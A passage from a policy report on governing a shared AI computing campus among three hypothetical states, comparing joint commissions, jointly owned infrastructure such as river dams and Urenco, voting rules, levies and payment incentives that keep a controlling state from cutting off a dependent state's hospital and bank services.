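A realistic package for the campus would start with methods that work today. Before the campus opened, the company would register its chips, and inspectors would check a random sample and seal the power and water meters. D's hospitals and banks would start their access tests as soon as they registered their services. In the first two years, the parties would try out a traffic recorder, first on the hall that serves D. When the company replaced its chips after about five years, the parties could decide whether protected chips had become reliable enough to require.

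The three states need different information. H has to manage the site, O has to supervise the company, and D has to know whether it is safe and still has its service. The table shows one possible way to divide the information.

| Evidence | H sees | O sees | D sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Every chip on the campus | Every chip and its licence | Total capacity and whether the sample matched |
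| Power and water | Live readings | Hourly totals | Live load on the shared grid and water taken |
| Inspections | Full report on the building | Full report | Whether the site met each rule |
| Hashes and repeated work | Passed or failed | Passed or failed, with reasons | Passed or failed |
| Access tests | Failures linked to the site | Results for each country | All its own results and the average in O |
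| Automatic alarms | At once | At once | At once |

Until the traffic recorder or something similar works, D should not rely too heavily on a clean report. Inspectors could confirm the number of chips, the power use and the quality of D's service. They could not rule out a secret training run as confidently, so the treaty should describe that part of the report as an audit of the company's records, not as proof.

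The access tests would give D firmer evidence. Suppose the model's accuracy on test scans from D's hospitals falls from 95 to 92 per cent in March. After about 16 days, the drop is clear enough to raise an alarm. H's meter shows normal power, and requests sent from inside the campus on D's account get the same poor answers. A hospital in O sends the same scans and still gets the right diagnosis for 95 per cent of them. The company then has 48 hours to explain. If it says the model has not changed, inspectors can compare the hash of the weights serving D with the hash it registered, without copying the weights or seeing any patient's scan.

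## Setting up a joint commission or a jointly owned facility

The parties need someone to employ the inspectors who compare those hashes and to decide what happens if the hashes differ. A joint commission, which is a standing body of the parties that exchanges data, reviews plans and handles disagreements, could do both. Governments have created such bodies for rivers and uranium enrichment, with powers that range from giving advice to directing a shared company. D would be safest with a body that has real control over the campus, but O has the most reason to refuse such a body.

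### Consultation on the Mekong

The Mekong River Commission has little control over what its members build. The four states on the lower river founded it by treaty in 1995. A member that plans a dam on the main river must consult the other three, normally for six months, but the treaty expressly denies them a veto. A 1975 declaration had required the other states' approval for such projects, so the members gave up a veto they had formally held.

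In September 2010, Laos submitted its plans for the Xayaburi dam, the first on the lower main river. Cambodia and Vietnam wanted more research on fish and sediment. The commission's governing bodies decide unanimously, and they never agreed on whether the dam should go ahead. Laos held a groundbreaking ceremony in November 2012 anyway, and the dam began commercial operation in 2019. The consultation did lead the builders to improve the fish passages and the gates that let sediment through.

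A secretariat in Laos carries out the commission's work. Foreign donors have paid for much of it, and the members plan to cover the costs themselves by 2030. A consultative body like this might get D a better cooling system, but it could do little about an order like the one of 12 June, which took effect within hours.

### Approval on the Canadian border

Canada and the United States share a commission, the International Joint Commission, that can block some projects. Under the *Boundary Waters Treaty*, which Britain signed on Canada's behalf in 1909, neither country may build new works that change the level or flow of boundary waters on the other side without the commission's approval. Each country appoints three of the six commissioners, and a majority is four votes, so at least one commissioner from each country has to agree. If the vote is three to three, the commissioners from each country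 report to their own government, and the two governments try to settle the matter.

The commission has hardly ever refused an application. The Congressional Research Service, in *The International Joint Commission (IJC)* (2026), cites a count in which it approved 60 of 61 applications between 1909 and 1995, and it has approved the only one since. Its influence comes from the conditions it attaches, which can include protective works or compensation for people across the border. According to an older talk by the International Joint Commission, its boards supervised 40 approved works. It approved the Moses-Saunders Dam on the St. Lawrence River in 1952 and amended the order in 1956 and 2016. A compute commission would need the same power to reopen an approval whenever the company loads a more capable model.

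However, D would gain very little by copying the treaty unchanged. The approval rule covers lakes and rivers that form the border, and dams that raise the water level upstream, on the other side of the border. When a river flows from one country into the other, as from H into D, the upstream country keeps control of the water on its own side. People harmed downstream get only the legal remedies they would have if they lived upstream.

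The commission's other job is to study questions that either government refers to it. Its reports are not binding, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the two governments did not implement its 1962 recommendations on the Pembina River. The governments can jointly request a binding decision, which requires the Senate's consent on the American side, but as of 2019 they had never done so. The commission nevertheless says in its *History of the IJC* that it has resolved more than 100 matters since 1912.

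These studies are slow. In March 2024 the governments asked the commission to examine pollution in the Elk-Kootenai/y watershed, which crosses the border in the Rocky Mountains. The International Joint Commission's *Extension Granted to International Elk-Kootenai/y Watershed Study Board* (2026) explains that an American government shutdown and a labour dispute in British Columbia delayed the study board so much that it needed an extension to 9 December 2026. The board published its draft only on 1 December, according to the International Joint Commission's *International Elk-Kootenai/y Watershed Study Board Seeks Public Comment on Draft Report* (2026). H could build the whole campus in less than the 33 months between the request and the final report, and the commission still has to hold hearings and write its own recommendations after that.

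The commission costs little for what it does. The US Congress has given it $10.9 million a year since 2023, each government pays its own commissioners, and the two split joint expenses equally. It relies heavily on outside experts, of whom the Congressional Research Service (2019) counted about 300. The commissioners promise to be impartial and usually reach consensus, but it is unclear what the commission can do if a builder violates its conditions.

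### A dam with three owners

Mali, Mauritania and Senegal own the Manantali dam together. In 1972 they founded the Organisation pour la Mise en Valeur du fleuve Sénégal (OMVS) to develop the Senegal River, and in 1978 agreed that the main works on the river would be common property. Each state has an indivisible share, and no state may seize the works, according to a presentation by OMVS (2026). Without that rule, Mali could take over the dam, which is on its territory. Devex's *Organisation pour la Mise en Valeur du fleuve Senegal (OMVS)* adds that under a 1982 financing convention the states guarantee the loans jointly and severally, so a lender can claim the whole debt from any one of them.

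Heads of state set OMVS policy, a council of ministers can raise money, and a High Commission carries out the decisions. In another presentation, OMVS (2026) says it decides by consensus, without a vote. A separate company, SOGEM, holds the dam and its power station. In 2001 SOGEM hired a subsidiary of Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, to run them for 15 years. If D, H and O hired a foreign contractor to run the campus, the contractor's home state would become another upstream state, so that state would have to accept the treaty before the contractor was hired.

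The members divided the costs according to the benefits each could expect. ESMAP's *The Potential of Regional Power Sector Integration* (2010), a case study for a World Bank energy programme, explains that they estimated the value of irrigation, electricity and shipping, then agreed on fixed shares. Mali receives 52 per cent of the electricity, Senegal 33 and Mauritania 15. They valued shipping at $1.2 billion and irrigation at $250 million, but almost no shipping developed. The financing convention allows the members to adjust the shares, but they have been reluctant to do so, and a consensus rule lets any state that would lose from a revision block it. Forecasts of computing needs will probably become outdated sooner than the shipping forecast did, so shares in a computing campus should expire after a few years unless the owners renew them.

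Joint ownership protected the three governments better than the people along the river. The power project's designers gave priority to releasing an artificial flood each year so that farmers downstream could cultivate 50,000 hectares. The flood would have meant losing $14 million of electricity to grow $4.5 million of crops, but the planners thought the social benefits justified the loss. All three countries were short of power, however, and ESMAP's study found that the operator had apparently released no floods.

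The owners also could not make one another pay. By April 2025 Mali owed SOGEM more than $94 million, a debt that SOGEM's director general called a "matter of life or death" for the dam, according to Africanews' *Mali urged to pay enormous outstanding debt for regional hydroelectric dam* (2025). Mali takes more than half the electricity and hosts the power station, so its partners would have trouble cutting off its supply.

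A share in the dam is also of little use without a working power line. In July 2026, sabotage of the line from Manantali interrupted the water supply in Mali's capital (Africanews, *Mali : reprise de l'approvisionnement en eau potable à Bamako*, 2026). D's hospitals would likewise need a second data cable to the campus in case the first was cut.

### Uranium enrichment under the Treaty of Almelo

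Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands went further and put a secret technology, the gas centrifuge, under joint control. Centrifuges spin uranium to separate out the isotope that reactors need, and they can also produce material for bombs. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, the three governments agreed to develop centrifuges together through commercial companies, which became Urenco.

The treaty, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives a Joint Committee of the governments the power to approve where the companies build major plants and to decide on secrecy rules, exports and any transfer of the technology to other countries. The companies must carry out the committee's directives. Each government has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The chair rotates yearly, and the governments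 pay equal shares of the committee's expenses.

D could use the treaty's clause on customers as a model. The companies must use their "best endeavours" to fill all orders from customers in the three countries, even if this requires new plants. This duty resembles the weak promise in the Pax Silica Declaration, but it becomes binding if the customer's country provides any missing money. A version for computing would oblige O's company to add chips for D's hospitals once D had paid for them.

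Later treaties extended the arrangement to other countries without making them full partners. Urenco says the treaties of Washington and Cardiff apply the same conditions in the United States and France. According to a treaty preamble published by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear archive, the Washington agreement still covers Urenco's plant in Eunice, New Mexico. The United States hosts technology there that three other governments supervise, much as H would host a campus that O supervises.

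The secrecy rules did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, from taking centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s. Pakistan used them in its nuclear weapons programme. O would cite this leak to oppose any commission whose staff could see model weights. D's worry about the Almelo model is that, under a unanimity rule, O could block any directive that restored D's service.

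### Shared bodies for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect and audit any AI project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The IAEA has permanent inspectors, whose findings are more credible than a rival state's accusations. But it mostly inspects states that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. O would probably ask for the same privilege. Supporters can reply that governments can accept inspections of commercial sites, and that the United States has offered its civilian nuclear plants for inspection since 1980. That argument applies to a campus that serves hospitals and banks, but not to O's military clusters.

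A joint research centre would build AI systems as well as study them. In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested one modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. CERN's members have one vote each, contribute according to national income and use machines that none of them would build alone. D's university laboratories could get computing time in the same way. However, CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. If a joint AI centre published the weights of a dangerous model, attackers would get them too. Almelo let three states share a technology and keep it secret under common rules, which suggests an answer, but those states were allies and the designs still leaked. A joint centre would also be far more expensive than CERN, since the campus's chips alone would cost roughly 15 times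 CERN's annual budget.

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), named for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. Having a single laboratory would remove the race that gives companies a reason to neglect safety.

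The proposals differ on where the monopoly should begin. According to the review by Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil reserve training above 10^24 FLOP for MAGIC. Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would take over at 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could train anything above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The campus could finish a run of that size in about a day. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model it released in 2024, so Bilge's laboratory would start out behind the companies it was meant to replace. Cass-Beggs and others would give a joint laboratory any project above a "tolerable" level of risk, with no fixed compute threshold. Its members would have to vote on what is tolerable, which makes the voting rule even more important.

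Whoever controlled MAGIC would control the most powerful AI in the world. Its defenders can argue that the governments sharing the laboratory would watch each other, while nobody would watch a company or state that won a race. This is plausible for rivals of similar strength, but D has no chips or researchers to withdraw in protest, so it would depend on the goodwill of the stronger members.

Rival governments might trust a machine more easily than an institution. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust to inspect and enforce rules. The jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would do part of that job, alongside simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. Petrie and colleagues would have the chips themselves do the job. The chips could enforce rules agreed by a minimum number of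 states, and large training runs could require approval from several states.

The chips in this design may stop without regular updates, so if the states in the quorum can't agree on the next update, the campus could shut down, including the hospitals' model. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules, and reading scans should be one of those workloads. The chips should also keep running under the last agreed rules until the states approve new ones.

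### Seats and decisions for the campus

H, O and D would each appoint one commissioner, with one vote, to a commission for the campus. The company, D's hospitals and the farmers along the river could attend and speak. At Manantali, local farmers and fishermen joined the consultative water commission only after 2002, when they had already lived with the dam for 15 years. Commissioners should serve fixed five-year terms so that a government cannot dismiss its own commissioner for an unwelcome vote.

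All three states should have to agree before anyone changes the campus schedule, admits another state or lets protected technology leave the site. These decisions change the terms each state accepted, and if a vote fails, the existing terms stay in force. A majority should be enough for routine work such as inspections, studies and a budget below an agreed ceiling, because a unanimity rule would let O veto an inspection of its own company.

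In a shortage there may be no time to vote. The Boundary Waters Treaty solves this by ranking the uses of water: domestic and sanitary uses first, then navigation, then power and irrigation. The campus schedule could similarly rank hospitals first, then payments, other customers and training. H's grid operator could then cut the load during a heatwave without asking the commission.

The commission also needs a technical panel that can judge whether a model is dangerous. H, O and D could each name one expert and together choose two more from other countries. If they cannot agree on those two within 30 days, an outside official should appoint them. Under the Treaty of Almelo, the president of the European Court of Human Rights appoints an arbitrator when a party fails to do so. Three of the five experts should be enough for a finding, so that nobody can block the panel by staying away.

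> *Illustrative clause on review:* The panel shall report within 10 days of an emergency interruption. The interruption may continue after 14 days only if the panel finds that a serious and imminent danger justifies it. The panel shall review that finding every 30 days. The Parties may set a finding aside by unanimous vote.

### What the voting rule changes

Suppose O has stopped D's service, citing a danger in the model, and H and D object. The outcome depends on the voting rule and on what happens when the vote fails. The last column of the table shows the outcome if H then changed sides.

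| Voting rule | H and D object | Only D objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the cut-off takes all three votes | Cut-off continues | Cut-off continues |
| Extending the cut-off takes all three votes | Service returns on day 14 | Service returns on day 14 |
| Extending the cut-off takes two votes | Service returns on day 14 | Cut-off continues |
| Votes match contributions, and O pays 60 per cent | Cut-off continues | Cut-off continues |
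| The panel decides unless all three states overrule it | Depends on the panel | Depends on the panel |

The first two rules both require unanimity but give opposite results, so a treaty that says only that the commission "shall decide by consensus" does not settle which state gets its way. If ending a cut-off takes all three votes, O can keep D offline indefinitely. If extending a cut-off takes all three votes, D can force O to go on running a model that may be dangerous, and O will not sign such a treaty.

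A simple majority rule could be unfair to D because O can influence H's vote. H needs O's licence for its next chips, so O could offer to speed up the licence if H changed its vote. D would then lose by two votes to one, although the danger had not changed.

Weighted votes would help only the largest contributor, and a party's share of the votes can misrepresent its influence. If O and H had 45 per cent each and D had 10, any two of them would form a majority, so D would have as much influence as O. If O had more than half, the other two would have no influence.

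Leaving the decision to the panel suits both sides better than a vote. O would have to convince three of the five experts and could not be outvoted by two customers who want their service back. D would not have to rely on H. The World Trade Organization uses a similar rule for its dispute panels, whose reports take effect, subject to appeal, unless every member rejects them. O will object that the experts could be wrong about a danger for which O would be held responsible. If the panel splits three to two against O, the treaty could let O hold the service at its minimum level for another 30 days while the panel collects more evidence.

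### Paying for the commission

The states should not pay for the commission out of their annual budgets, because the Elk-Kootenai/y study lost time to one government's shutdown and SOGEM came close to failure over one member's debts. The company could pay a levy on its registered capacity, as a condition of its permit in H. At $20 a year for each H100-equivalent, the campus would raise:

700,000 × $20 = $14 million a year

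That is somewhat more than Congress gives the International Joint Commission. A chip that rents for $2 an hour can earn about $17,500 a year, so the levy would take roughly 0.1 per cent of that. The company should pay the levy a year in advance into the commission's own account, which neither H nor O could freeze.

Funding the commission through a levy on capacity gives it a reason to welcome larger campuses. The treaty should therefore cap the commission's budget and return any surplus to the company. The levy should also apply to all registered chips, whether or not they are running. Otherwise the company could retaliate for an unfavorable inspection by switching some off to reduce the commission's income.

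### Joint ownership of one hall

D does not need to own the whole campus. Its hospitals and banks use 5,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $156 million at $500,000 for 16. Over a five-year life, that is $31 million a year before electricity, buildings and staff. Renting the same chips around the clock at $2 an hour would cost about $88 million a year. H, O and D could put these chips in a separate hall and own it through a company like SOGEM.

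A rule like the one at Manantali would stop H from seizing the hall, but it would not protect D against O, which could still order the company to withdraw its model. The owners would therefore also need a duty like Almelo's to keep supplying customers, and O would have to license the replacement chips in advance.

O may accept joint ownership of one hall more readily than joint control of the campus, because the hall would contain only the models that D uses and O's most advanced research would stay elsewhere. H might be less enthusiastic, since it would give up some authority over a building on its own land for a neighbour's benefit.

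### Absent states and missing data

A commission can fail because the most important state never joins, as China never joined the Mekong commission. Guinea, where the Senegal River rises, left the river's earlier organisation before the other three members founded OMVS in 1972. It could attend OMVS meetings as an observer after 1992 and joined only in 2006. If O stayed out of the campus commission, H and D could still manage the river and the grid together, but they would have no say over access to the model.

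The treaties of Washington and Cardiff offer a way to add a state later. If a firm from a fourth state bought the campus, that state could sign a short agreement accepting the same conditions, and H, O and D would not have to renegotiate their treaty. Observer status would be a poor substitute because an observer can listen to the commission's discussions without accepting any duty.

Other institutions still have members but lack information because they cannot obtain it without the cooperation of states. After India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty in April 2025, the Permanent Indus Commission of India and Pakistan lost the data exchanges it depends on. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in 2009 and has tested nuclear weapons several times since.

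The campus commission should therefore receive meter readings and test results directly from the equipment, so that no ministry has to forward them. It needs legal powers to obtain all other information. The International Joint Commission can take evidence on oath, and Canada and the United States promised to pass laws that compel witnesses to appear. Both H and O would need similar laws, because the company's engineers work in H while its managers and many of its records are in O.

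O might still refuse to show the panel why it considers a model dangerous, arguing that the evidence would reveal its intelligence sources. O could then show the evidence only to the two outside experts, in a secure room in O, under secrecy rules like those in the Treaty of Almelo. If O refuses even that, the panel should treat the danger as unproven, and D's service would return on day 14.

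## Giving the controlling state a reason to join and stay

The rule that D's service returns on day 14 works only while O remains a party and obeys it. Without a treaty, O can already run its company, license its chips and cut D off whenever it likes. Before signing, its government will compare the treaty with its best alternative, which is to keep selling D the service commercially and remain free to stop. O earns money from D's hospitals either way, so a promise of their business is no reason to sign. The treaty has to offer O something it cannot get alone, and keep offering it, because O can reconsider once D's hospitals depend on the campus.

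### The Columbia River Treaty

Canada and the United States faced a similar problem on the Columbia River, which rises in British Columbia and flows through Washington State to the Pacific. Melting snow used to send much of the year's water down the river within a few months, flooding American towns and passing American power stations faster than they could use it. Dams in Canada could hold the water back until winter, but they would flood Canadian valleys, and the United States would get most of the benefit.

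The Columbia River Treaty, which took effect in 1964, gave Canada a reason to build three dams. It obliged Canada to provide 15.5 million acre-feet (19 billion cubic metres) of water storage. The dams doubled the river's storage, according to the overview *Columbia River Treaty* (2014).

The United States compensated Canada for this in two ways. Engineers calculated how much more electricity the American system could generate with the Canadian storage, and Canada received half of that amount, delivered to the border. The United States also paid $64.4 million for 60 years of flood protection. It paid as each dam began to operate and could deduct money for delays. For the Arrow Lakes dam, for example, it owed $52.1 million, less $192,100 for every month the dam was late.

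British Columbia did not need the electricity yet, so it sold the first 30 years of its share to American utilities for about $254 million. With the flood payments, this covered a large part of the cost of the dams, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, an American regional planning body.

People near the reservoirs did less well. According to Canadian Geographic's *‘We want to let the salmon know we’re still here’*, the Arrow Lakes can rise and fall by the height of a nine-storey building, depending on American flood-control needs. Three First Nations each gained 5 per cent of the power revenue only through four-year agreements, which the Province of B.C.'s *Columbia River Treaty News* announced in 2023. If O or D pays H for the campus's use of water and electricity, the campus schedule should reserve part of the money for farmers along the river from the start.

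### Renegotiation during a trade war

After the flood terms changed automatically in September 2024, the United States could call for Canadian storage only if its own reservoirs could not control the flood, and it would have to compensate Canada for losses. The power share had no expiry date, and American critics wanted to reduce it. *Rebalance the Columbia River Treaty* (2022) argued that the United States was overpaying and should give the ten years' notice needed to end the power terms.

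The formula was open to this dispute because it compares the real river with a hypothetical one without Canadian dams. *Agreement in Principle*, a Province of B.C. web page on the negotiations, says Canada's share could have fallen to zero by the end of the 2020s or continued at a lower level, depending on the assumptions.

The operators on both sides also had to agree on a plan for the dams six years ahead, and without one nobody could calculate Canada's share. Bankes (2026), in *Continuing Implementation of Revisions to the Columbia River Treaty*, argues that the United States withheld its approval of new plans from 2018 onwards to gain leverage. He infers this from annual reports in which a joint engineering board attributed the delay to the negotiations, but says it is hard to tell how much the tactic achieved.

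In July 2024 the two countries reached a non-binding agreement in principle. Canada would reserve 3.6 million acre-feet of storage for American flood protection, 60 per cent less than before, and could use almost a third of the treaty storage for its own purposes instead of joint power operations. The United States would pay $37.6 million a year for flood protection until 2044, rising with inflation. Once a new treaty took effect, the United States would pay another $16.6 million a year for benefits such as irrigation and navigation. Two years of the new flood payments would exceed what the United States paid in 1964 for sixty years of flood protection, though prices have risen about tenfold since then.

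Canada's power share would follow a fixed schedule instead of the disputed formula. It would fall from an average of 305 megawatts to 225, still enough to power more than a fifth of the campus. That autumn, the governments used interim agreements to put the power schedule into effect until 2044 and the flood terms into effect for three years. If the operators cannot agree on a new plan, the previous one now continues, so neither side gains by blocking a new one.

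The new American administration paused the talks on a full treaty in March 2025. Some Canadians wanted to cancel the existing Columbia River Treaty to gain leverage in the tariff dispute. British Columbia's energy minister, Adrian Dix, replied that cancellation would take ten years and so would have little effect on that dispute, according to Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Trump Administration Pauses Columbia River Treaty Negotiations As It Reviews International Engagements*. It is also unclear whether a country could withdraw its notice of termination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Columbia River Treaty Review*.

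Relations then became much worse. In August 2026 the United States imposed 50 per cent tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada promised to match them, according to AP's *A trade war between Canada and the US deepens rupture* (2026). British Columbia's premier did not rule out taxing or restricting energy exports, as Steacy (2026) reported in *B.C. premier not ruling out leveraging energy exports after ‘extortionate’ trade war*.

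The province still described the treaty talks as paused in July 2026, but cooperation on the river had continued. In June 2025, three months into the pause, the operators adopted a new flood plan. Regular benefits can evidently keep an agreement working through a serious dispute, though a harder test will come when the interim flood terms expire, in July 2027 according to Bankes or that September according to an opinion piece in The Spokesman-Review. The Spokesman-Review also reported that the payments for 2026 and 2027 needed approval from Congress.

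D cannot simply copy this bargain. On the Columbia, the richer country is downstream and pays the poorer one. O is both upstream and rich, so a fee that mattered to British Columbia might make little difference to O's budget. The rules on payment are easier to borrow:

> *Illustrative clause on payment:* The dependent State shall pay for reserved capacity each month, after the capacity has been available. If the Parties have not agreed on new figures by 1 January, the last agreed figures continue. No payment is due for any day on which the upstream State interrupts the service.

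### Finding a price

Suppose the treaty reserves a tenth of the campus, or 100 megawatts, for D's hospitals, banks, laboratories and companies. These users pay the company the usual rent. O's government gives up the freedom to redirect the chips to its own users in a shortage, and D gains a service it can count on. Say that freedom is worth 3 to O, in an invented unit, and the reliable service is worth 8 to D. Any payment from D to O between 3 and 8 leaves both better off than without the deal.

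The deal creates a gain of 8 − 3 = 5. If D and O divide it equally, as Canada and the United States divided the additional electricity, D pays 5.5 to O. O then gains 5.5 − 3 = 2.5, and D gains 8 − 5.5 = 2.5. If the campus also raises H's electricity costs by 1, D and O have to compensate H out of the same gain, which leaves 4 to divide.

The range of possible payments depends on each side's alternatives. If D had a substitute worth 4, the guarantee would add only 4, so D would pay no more than that. D therefore has a good reason to maintain a substitute even if it never uses it. If O expects to win concessions worth 4 by threatening a cut-off, giving up that threat raises its cost to 7, so only payments between 7 and 8 remain possible.

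The parties can also fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. O has a reason to exaggerate its cost, and D to understate how much it needs the service. If O demands 7 and D insists that the guarantee is worth only 5, they will not agree, although a payment of 6 would suit both. Auditors can narrow the gap by checking what the same chips would earn elsewhere. They cannot put a market price on O's freedom to act in a crisis, so O and D will still have to negotiate that part of O's claim.

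### The temptation to cut access once

A fair price may persuade O to sign, but O must also decide every year whether to keep its promise. Suppose O gets a payoff of 6 in each year, or round, in which it cooperates. If it cuts access, it gets 10 that year, perhaps because it has chips to spare during a shortage or wins a trade concession. After that it gets only 2 a year, because D and other partners stop paying and buy elsewhere.

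Let *w* be the value O places on next year's benefits compared with this year's. At *w* = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 now. If the arrangement has no fixed end, the two courses are worth:

Cooperating: 6 + 6*w* + 6*w*² + … = 6 ÷ (1 − *w*)

Cutting access: 10 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 10 + 2*w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

Cooperating is at least as good if:

*w* ≥ (10 − 6) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.5

O gains 4 immediately by cutting access but loses 4 in every later year. It therefore keeps its promise only if it values a payoff next year at least half as much as the same payoff this year.

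Most governments are patient enough to pass that test, but *w* also includes the chance that O will still need its partners next year. A state that expects a lasting lead in AI may think that its own systems will soon do the research, find substitutes for scarce minerals and give it an unmatched military advantage. If O would otherwise value next year at 0.9 but sees only a 50 per cent chance of still needing the others, *w* falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and O cuts access despite being fairly patient.

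The expected lead may not last. MIRI researchers estimated that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States stopped. But O acts on what it believes, and it may believe the lead will last if its company has just released a much stronger model.

D can change O's calculation by changing the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Lowest *w* at which O cooperates |
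|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| O receives 1 more for each year of cooperation | 0.375 |
| O loses a deposit of 2 if it cuts access | 0.33 |
| O gets 5 a year after a cut-off, instead of 2 | 0.8 |
| O gets 6 a year after a cut-off | 1, so cutting always pays |

In the first two changes, D makes cooperation more rewarding for O or a cut-off more harmful to it. In the last two, O hardly needs its partners. If O does as well alone as it does under the treaty, its promise is not credible in this model, however patient it is.

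If D and its partners respond within three months instead of a year, O has only a quarter as long to benefit from cutting access. An annual *w* of 0.45 corresponds to about 0.82 per quarter, well above 0.5. Monthly payments that stop automatically are therefore better than a year-end review.

The example makes the harsh assumption that the partners never forgive O. D's hospitals need the model, so D would be tempted to resume payments as soon as O restored access, and O would know this. Permanent punishment would also be wrong if O had cut access because of a real danger. The panel's finding can distinguish such an interruption from an unjustified one. If the panel accepts an interruption, the partners should suspend payments for that period but impose no further penalty.

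### What dependent states can offer

An inducement for O should be valuable every year, and O should lose it soon after breaking its promise. Money meets both conditions, but the amounts are small for a state as rich as O. Payments may work better if they go to people in O who can influence the government. Under the Columbia River Treaty, British Columbia receives the revenue from Canada's share of the power, and under a 1963 agreement Canada cannot end or amend the treaty without the province's consent. If part of D's payment went to a region or a public hospital fund in O, the recipients would have a reason to object to a cut-off.

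Electricity and sites are probably worth more. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a plan from the Carnegie Endowment, models the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the United States, opening a year late would cost such a site about $540 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million. The paper describes its conclusions as tentative because much of the relevant data is private. If the loss grew in proportion to size, a year's delay would cost the campus more than $5 billion.

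H can therefore offer O's company a fast permit and grid connection instead of a tax cut, and make both conditional on O's signature. This is valuable because new data centres can wait up to ten years for a connection in the Netherlands and up to seven in Germany. D shares H's grid, so it could also help by supplying spare power or approving a line across its territory. But O benefits from speed only once. H and D should therefore release the power hall by hall, so that the company gets the next connection only if O has kept the access guarantee for the previous halls.

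A host keeps some leverage, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare with that of the oil exporters in OPEC. They argue that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing could do real damage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. This leverage is awkward for D, because H cannot shut down the campus without also stopping the scans in D's hospitals.

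Access to customers is a steadier incentive. According to the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. While demand is high, the company could rent D's share to someone else, so it would worry about losing many customers but not much about losing one. If dozens of governments reserved public contracts for companies whose home states had signed the treaty, O's company would have a strong reason to lobby for signature. If O still refused, those governments would have to do without O's models, so their threat is credible only if they have a tolerable alternative.

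Some dependent states control things that O's industry needs. The Netherlands may rely on American models, but American chip designers rely on the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Minerals give other states similar leverage, as China demonstrated with gallium and germanium. However, an order from O can stop a hospital's service in an evening, whereas a halt in deliveries of machines or minerals may take months to reduce O's supply of chips. These goods are therefore better suited to a long-term exchange, in which each side promises to keep supplying the other as long as it is supplied in return.

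Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, a coalition of democracies that would combine its members' sites, power, capital and supply chains. It would also fast-track investments from allied countries and adopt a common industrial policy for critical minerals. This would give O more than D could offer alone. But the coalition is meant to keep authoritarian states from leading in AI, not to protect its members from one another, so D would still have to negotiate its access guarantee. If D is not a democracy, it would presumably not be invited.

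### Access in return for restraint

O may care more about what other states do with its chips than about what they pay, as the United States' May 2025 agreements with Gulf states suggest. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) reports that the first phase of the Saudi agreement let the state-backed company Humain buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. The administration was also reportedly considering a deal that would give the Emirati company G42 the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027. That is about one and a half times the size of the campus.

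The Gulf states could offer energy and capital, and Washington could ask for security in return. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended that companies receiving many chips cut their financial ties to China and other adversaries, remove equipment from firms such as Huawei and meet strict cybersecurity standards. They also wanted the host governments to back these promises with legal guarantees. These are recommendations, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected many of the actual terms to stay secret. The agreements are therefore good evidence that states exchange chips for political and commercial benefits, but weak evidence of the exact terms.

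These security conditions all bind the buyer. A government can meet all of them and still face new restrictions later. D should therefore put its promises and the access guarantee in the same treaty, so that D may suspend its promises if O breaks the guarantee.

In the campus case, D could promise to stop chips from being resold to customers O has barred, and to report any large training run by its laboratories. The resale promise is very valuable if D is a trading centre through which smugglers move chips. The reporting promise has little value as long as D can't afford a large training run.

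The Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a similar exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Many of those states complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promises. D would have the same complaint if its own duties were precise and O's were vague, so inspectors should be able to check that both states fulfil their duties.

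### Trade measures against outsiders

Parties can also make staying outside the treaty costly. The Montreal Protocol required its members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from states that had not joined. Producers in those states would have lost most of their foreign customers, so they had a reason to want their governments to join.

A compute treaty could similarly forbid its parties to sell chips or rent large amounts of computing to outsiders. This would pressure a potential host or a small supplier, but would not work against O. If O stayed out and the parties refused to trade computing with it, D's hospitals would have to give up the model they were trying to protect.

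Tariffs on O's other exports would avoid that problem, but they work poorly for a small country. Canada matched the American tariffs of August 2026 dollar for dollar, but it sends nearly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, whose economy is about ten times the size of its own, as AP noted. D would need a large group of states to impose tariffs with it, and each might have to defend its tariffs at the World Trade Organization. O could also retaliate by restricting chip supplies. Trade measures are therefore more useful for keeping smaller suppliers and hosts in the treaty once O has joined.

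### Does payment reward coercion?

Paying O to keep the hospitals online may look like paying a blackmailer. If O learns that threatening a cut-off raises the fee, it will threaten again, and other upstream states will copy it. This objection is serious because a useful threat raised O's minimum price from 3 to 7 in the pricing example.

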